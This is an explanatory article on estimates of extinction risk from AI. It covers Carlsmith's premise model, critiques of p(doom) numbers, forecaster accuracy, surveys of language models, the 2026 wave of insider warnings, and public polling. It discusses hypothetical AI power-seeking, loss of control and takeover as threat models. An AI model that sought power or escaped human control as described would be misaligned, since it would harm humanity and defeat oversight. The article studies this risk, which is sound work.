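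Small changes to the premises can move the total that far. Carlsmith gave the third and fifth premises 40 per cent each. The total would be 2.9 per cent if both were 30 per cent, 8 per cent if both were 50 per cent, and 11.6 per cent if both were 60 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that AI alignment proves this difficult is 30 or 50 per cent.

Carlsmith ran similar tests with low and high values for all the premises and got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". The calculation is still useful because two people whose totals are 1 and 20 per cent can go through the premises and find out whether they disagree about the technology or about how people would respond to it.

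In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates treated the inputs as uncertain and put the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent as a best estimate. Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, the average risk is 12.5 per cent. But the risk is 73 per cent in one of the eight possible combinations and about 8 per cent or less in the other seven. Someone who doesn't know which combination is true still has to allow for the 73 per cent case, so the average remains the better guide to action.

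### Long chains and vivid stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this kind of calculation can commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the final probability even if it adds no real doubt. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent gets 26 per cent from six premises, but only 11 per cent if they divide the same argument into ten.

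It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Anyone judging Carlsmith's fifth premise has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every precaution. In that world, regulators and companies have probably performed worse than we would expect today, so the next failure is more likely. Anyone who forgets this will estimate too low a probability. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as power-seeking by systems that people built out of curiosity rather than from any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his product as a lower bound and added a percentage point or two.

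He checked for the first problem by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. But he already knew his earlier answer and was trying to be consistent, so the agreement is only weak reassurance. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

A vivid story can have the opposite effect. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

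Stories about AI takeover may raise estimates in the same way, and AI's novelty may raise them further. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* quotes James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate familiar risks but fear new ones, and are more afraid of flying than of driving although driving is more dangerous. Carlsmith shares some of this suspicion. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects most such visions of the future to be wrong. He also discussed it mostly with people who were already worried about AI.

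Listing premises partly protects against the effect of vividness, because a person has to consider every step of the story. But nobody has measured how strong either bias is in estimates of AI risk, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability can be justified to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. Shendruk presented their argument to new readers in September 2026, after Hubinger's post, and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

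One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change it by only about 20 per cent. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from other treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI resembles past events much less than a eurozone exit did.

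Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

The third is to trust the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that figure. The participants' written explanations contained few quantitative models and much speculation, for example that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

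Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, but they do object to basing policies on them, because a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do. If it banned the open release of AI models, for instance, it would have to justify the burden on companies and researchers, and an expert's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction would not be enough. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, calls such predictions "prophecies" that depend on "critical untestable assumptions".

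### Could extinct species serve as past cases?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider using past animal extinctions to estimate the probability, but reject the idea. The extinction record supports their view, because the estimate depends almost entirely on which species one counts. The Red List's figures imply that about 0.16 per cent of species have died out per century since 1500. But 81 per cent of the largest plant-eating land mammal species disappeared, as did every other human species alive 100,000 years ago.

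Humans are a single widespread species, large, and human, so one could defend using any of the three reference classes. Replacing the 40 per cent in Carlsmith's fifth premise with the figure for the largest mammals would raise his total to about 10 per cent, while using the Red List's rate per century would lower it to about 0.02 per cent.

A count of extinctions also measures the wrong outcome, because that premise concerns disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights, but the record of extinct species can't give us a percentage for the risk from AI.

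Smaller accidents caused by AI might seem a better starting point for estimating the risk, as small impacts are for asteroids. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI causing the largest of these harms below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. He sees an advantage in this approach because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

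The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that we can extrapolate from small disasters to large ones for AI. A one-kilometre asteroid obeys the same physics as a ten-metre one, whereas a superintelligence might behave quite differently from a chatbot. A trend based on the few deaths so far would probably predict a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, and people fear systems that nobody has built.

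### Forecasters' track records

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the next few years, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

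These misses are a reason to distrust forecasts that dangerous AI is far away, including those behind some low estimates of extinction risk. But they don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about the danger, since an AI that wins medals may still be easy to control. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so we can't use the results to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

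Better records might not help either. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives one-in-a-million events a 1 per cent chance exaggerates the danger ten-thousandfold, but will nearly always lose only 0.0001 points per forecast and can still look excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two perfectly informed forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better one had the better score. With the logarithmic score, another common method, it would take about a hundred million. That method also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens, which could encourage forecasters to give high estimates when in doubt.

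Debate changed few minds in the tournament, though the organisers paid participants to persuade one another. In the institute's later project, the worried group and the sceptics also ended about as far apart as they had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of these disagreements came from views about the world that extend well beyond AI. Someone who thinks societies usually adapt to new technology and someone who thinks the more intelligent side usually wins can each read the same news about AI as support for their own view.

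### Can people do without a number?

People who decline to give a probability often imply one anyway. LeCun says any estimate would be a wild guess, but he ranks the risk from AI well below that of nuclear war. Klainerman gives no figure but calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible", which makes little sense unless he considers the chance small. Governments also have to choose, and if they leave AI companies alone, they are acting as if the risk were too small, or the available remedies too poor, to justify interfering.

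Describing the risk in words instead of numbers can also mislead, because people interpret the same words differently. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano wrote in September of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks "significant risk" would hide his view, while 5 per cent at least lets others disagree with it.

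A rough estimate may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction by a tenth at a cost of $500 billion, and valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The measure would be worth its cost if the risk was above about 0.06 per cent. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent and Hubinger's of 10 per cent are both above that threshold, so the government would not have to decide between them.

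But "a tenth" is also a guess, and nobody has a track record of making such estimates either. A badly designed measure could increase the risk, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number can give a false impression of knowledge. But their argument applies equally to very low estimates, so it can't show that the risk is small enough to ignore. It better supports measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, such as independent testing of AI systems.

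Even an accurate probability of extinction may be the answer to the wrong question. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He suspects that people exchange p(doom) figures partly to avoid harder conversations about what to do.

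### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey's main question, on extinction or disempowerment, five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

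The models' close agreement is less impressive because developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys and many articles about p(doom), and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18 per cent of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

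A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair of them has a correlation of *r* in its errors, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but if it were only 0.1, the 241 models would still be worth fewer than ten independent ones. And if the texts they learned from are biased, adding more models trained on those texts won't remove the bias.

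More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest. The more capable models may have better information about what AI can do, but they may also reflect more of what worried people have written. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates varied less. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether it still gives a similar answer.

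## How has the public debate developed?

Until 2023, the argument that AI could end humanity circulated mainly in books, blogs and a small research field. By October 2026, one in three Americans polled said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. In between, heads of AI companies and then their employees took up the warning, and critics began to ask whose interests it served.

### From a single sentence to a call for a ban

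On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, having announced that month that he was leaving Google so that he could criticise the industry freely.

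The statement was easy to sign because it left out nearly everything people disagreed about. It gave no probability, cause or remedy, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 50 per cent could both accept it.

Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicted that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and urged governments to stop its development worldwide. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton signed this statement too, and so did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The company heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not. That statement had only called the risk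 of extinction a priority, whereas a ban would have stopped their companies' main project.

### The autumn of 2026

The next wave of debate began on 8 September, a few weeks after METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly", and that those working on the technology sincerely feared it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and the replies. Evan Hubinger's reply, in which he put the risk above 10 per cent within a decade, had 40 million views within two days.

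Other insiders voiced similar fears. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that they were common among her peers and that nobody had a viable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorem about random goals and had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not put a probability on extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to find a safe path at the current pace. These posts show that some people at all three companies were frightened, but not how many, because Zeteo collected posts only from people who agreed with Coxon.

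Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of present models than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent, the process I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote about Cortés and Pizarro, instead used the species comparison in interviews published by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, not to be confused with the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) notes Amodei's warning that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

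Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a slower pace, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. However, the Russian newspaper Kommersant pointed out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their products, American authorities could treat it as collusion.

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it. On 29 September he met the heads of six technology companies at the White House, where they signed what he described as a constitution for policing themselves. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

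Some politicians wanted binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Bannon also wanted federal action, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

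The warnings grew more urgent that month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he argues that the industry should stop treating superintelligence as inevitable and must not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban in response.

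Paul Christiano told a lecture audience in Toronto that most of them would probably die in an accident caused by AI. He also saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The Romanian broadcaster contrasts him with the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction in the near term.

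### Are the warnings advertising?

A company might have a commercial reason to call its product dangerous. Investors pay for powerful technology, and an AI that could end the world would have to be very powerful. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when its employees issued their warnings in September. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had objected in 2023 that many of the people warning about AI were also investing heavily in it.

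Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt". NDTV reports that he left Anthropic before his shares had vested, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise their value. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he would do so once the shares went on sale. The question is fair, and Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than Thomas's promise because it had a financial cost.

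Companies also usually play down the harm their products do. Swoboda and colleagues mention tobacco and energy firms, whose executives were more likely to minimise risks than exaggerate them. AI companies may be an exception, because an AI that seems dangerous also seems capable, whereas the danger of cigarettes doesn't make them seem any better.

Even a sincere warning about AI can attract investors, and it can also be wrong. Judging the size of the risk still requires examining the arguments, including those of people who don't sell AI. Hinton, for example, had left Google, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of advanced AI, although they are selling a book on the subject.

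### Do they help large companies?

Another objection is that fear of extinction leads to rules that only large companies can afford. A $5 million safety audit, for example, would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.025% of that revenue, but would cost a start-up with $10 million half of its revenue. An agreement to slow AI development could also protect the leading companies. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of how to regulate AI.

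California's main attempt to regulate catastrophic AI risks offers some evidence against the claim that large companies use fear of catastrophe to obtain such rules. In 2024 legislators passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, which would have spared most small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which they would probably have welcomed if they had been seeking such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it overlooked dangers from smaller models.

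The White House accord is a better example for the critics. After weeks of warnings that AI might kill everyone, the companies agreed to voluntary measures that left them largely supervising themselves. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that companies in every industry prefer self-regulation, so talk of extinction need not be the cause. They also thought such talk strengthened the case for outside supervision, but the accord shows that fear of extinction does not automatically lead to it.

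### Do they distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that attention to extinction leads to neglect of people whom AI is already harming. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell said the focus on existential threats drew attention away from "things that are really important right now". Branko Marcetic makes a related point in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), where he argues that exaggerated claims about AI's abilities have encouraged hospitals and armies to use it before it is ready, and have made people more willing to accept its mistakes. On this view, extinction talk could add to present harms by making AI seem more competent than it is.

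Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. If the critics were right, those who read about catastrophe would have become less worried about present harms.

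In the experiments, the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more throughout. Because the headlines were assigned at random, earlier differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. But reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than following weeks of news coverage. The experiments also measured worry, whereas critics are often concerned about legislators' time, newspaper space and research money, which can run short even if people are able to worry about both problems.

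Swoboda and colleagues examined this wider version of the claim by dividing it into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, changes in how companies discuss AI, and changes in what politicians propose. For each, they asked whether the effect existed, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

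Most of the claims failed at least one of these tests. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Newsom signed bills against deepfakes the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or rose as interest in existential risk increased.

Swoboda and colleagues show that critics had not proved their case by 2025, but their analysis relies on a few examples. They concede that there may be some trade-offs between reducing present harms and preventing extinction. Removing biased material from training data, for example, could do a lot to reduce present harms but very little to reduce the risk of extinction, so a laboratory with one team for both problems would have to choose which to work on.

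A poll taken a month after Coxon's resignation, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, suggests that people had not forgotten other dangers. Of those polled, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction. Nobody knows what the first two figures would have been without the headlines about extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments remain the better test.

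### What the public thinks

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, a month before the one-sentence statement, 19 per cent of 20,810 adults said they were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By late 2024 the share who were very or somewhat concerned about AI had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reports that it began to rise again after March 2025, which was before the controversy of 2026.

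Other pollsters used different questions. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in late October 2025. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarises a poll of 2,064 adults that Politico commissioned the week after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the October poll of 2,545 adults, which also covered hacking and jobs.

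| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
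| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

The results range from 33 to 73 per cent, mostly because the polls worded their questions differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high. The two polls that asked Americans to rate the size of the risk had fairly similar results. In Politico's poll, 37 per cent said that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain.

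Headlines often omit these distinctions. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* says that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The 53 per cent in the Yahoo poll included those who answered "somewhat likely", some of whom may have thought survival more likely.

Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Franzen is also less afraid of AI killing everyone than of some people using it to oppress and kill others.

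Existential risk is also only one of many worries. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that corrupt government officials again ranked first in Chapman University's annual survey of fears, while AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. The researchers conducted the survey in the spring, before the warnings from Anthropic's staff.

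Americans agree more widely that AI is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought so, while 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

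Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives people are offered. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac gave four options, 30 per cent wanted to stop until experts could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

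In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of respondents to a Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

### What changes people's minds

Researchers used a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 to see whether the arguments persuade people. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he had written with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

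Attendees twice answered AI Impacts' main question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Most people chose the same range both times, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median makes the change look larger because it moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

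| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, so that result could easily be due to chance.

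The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent agreed with the one-sentence statement of 2023 before the talk began. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70 per cent had agreed with it, as had about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some attendees may have given higher answers because they felt the speaker expected them to. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted, and the speaker was one of its two authors.

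The event also can't show which argument persuaded people. In 2024 AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which included the second species argument, and asked readers how compelling they found each one. Those readers mostly followed the subject already, so their votes are weak evidence of what would convince other people.

A better test would randomly assign people new to the subject to read the same case for AI risk with or without the comparison to gorillas, then ask them to estimate the risk immediately and again a few weeks later. If individual estimates typically varied by about 30 percentage points around the average, researchers would need around 565 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect. Because misleading comparisons can also persuade people, even a clear effect would not show that this one is sound.
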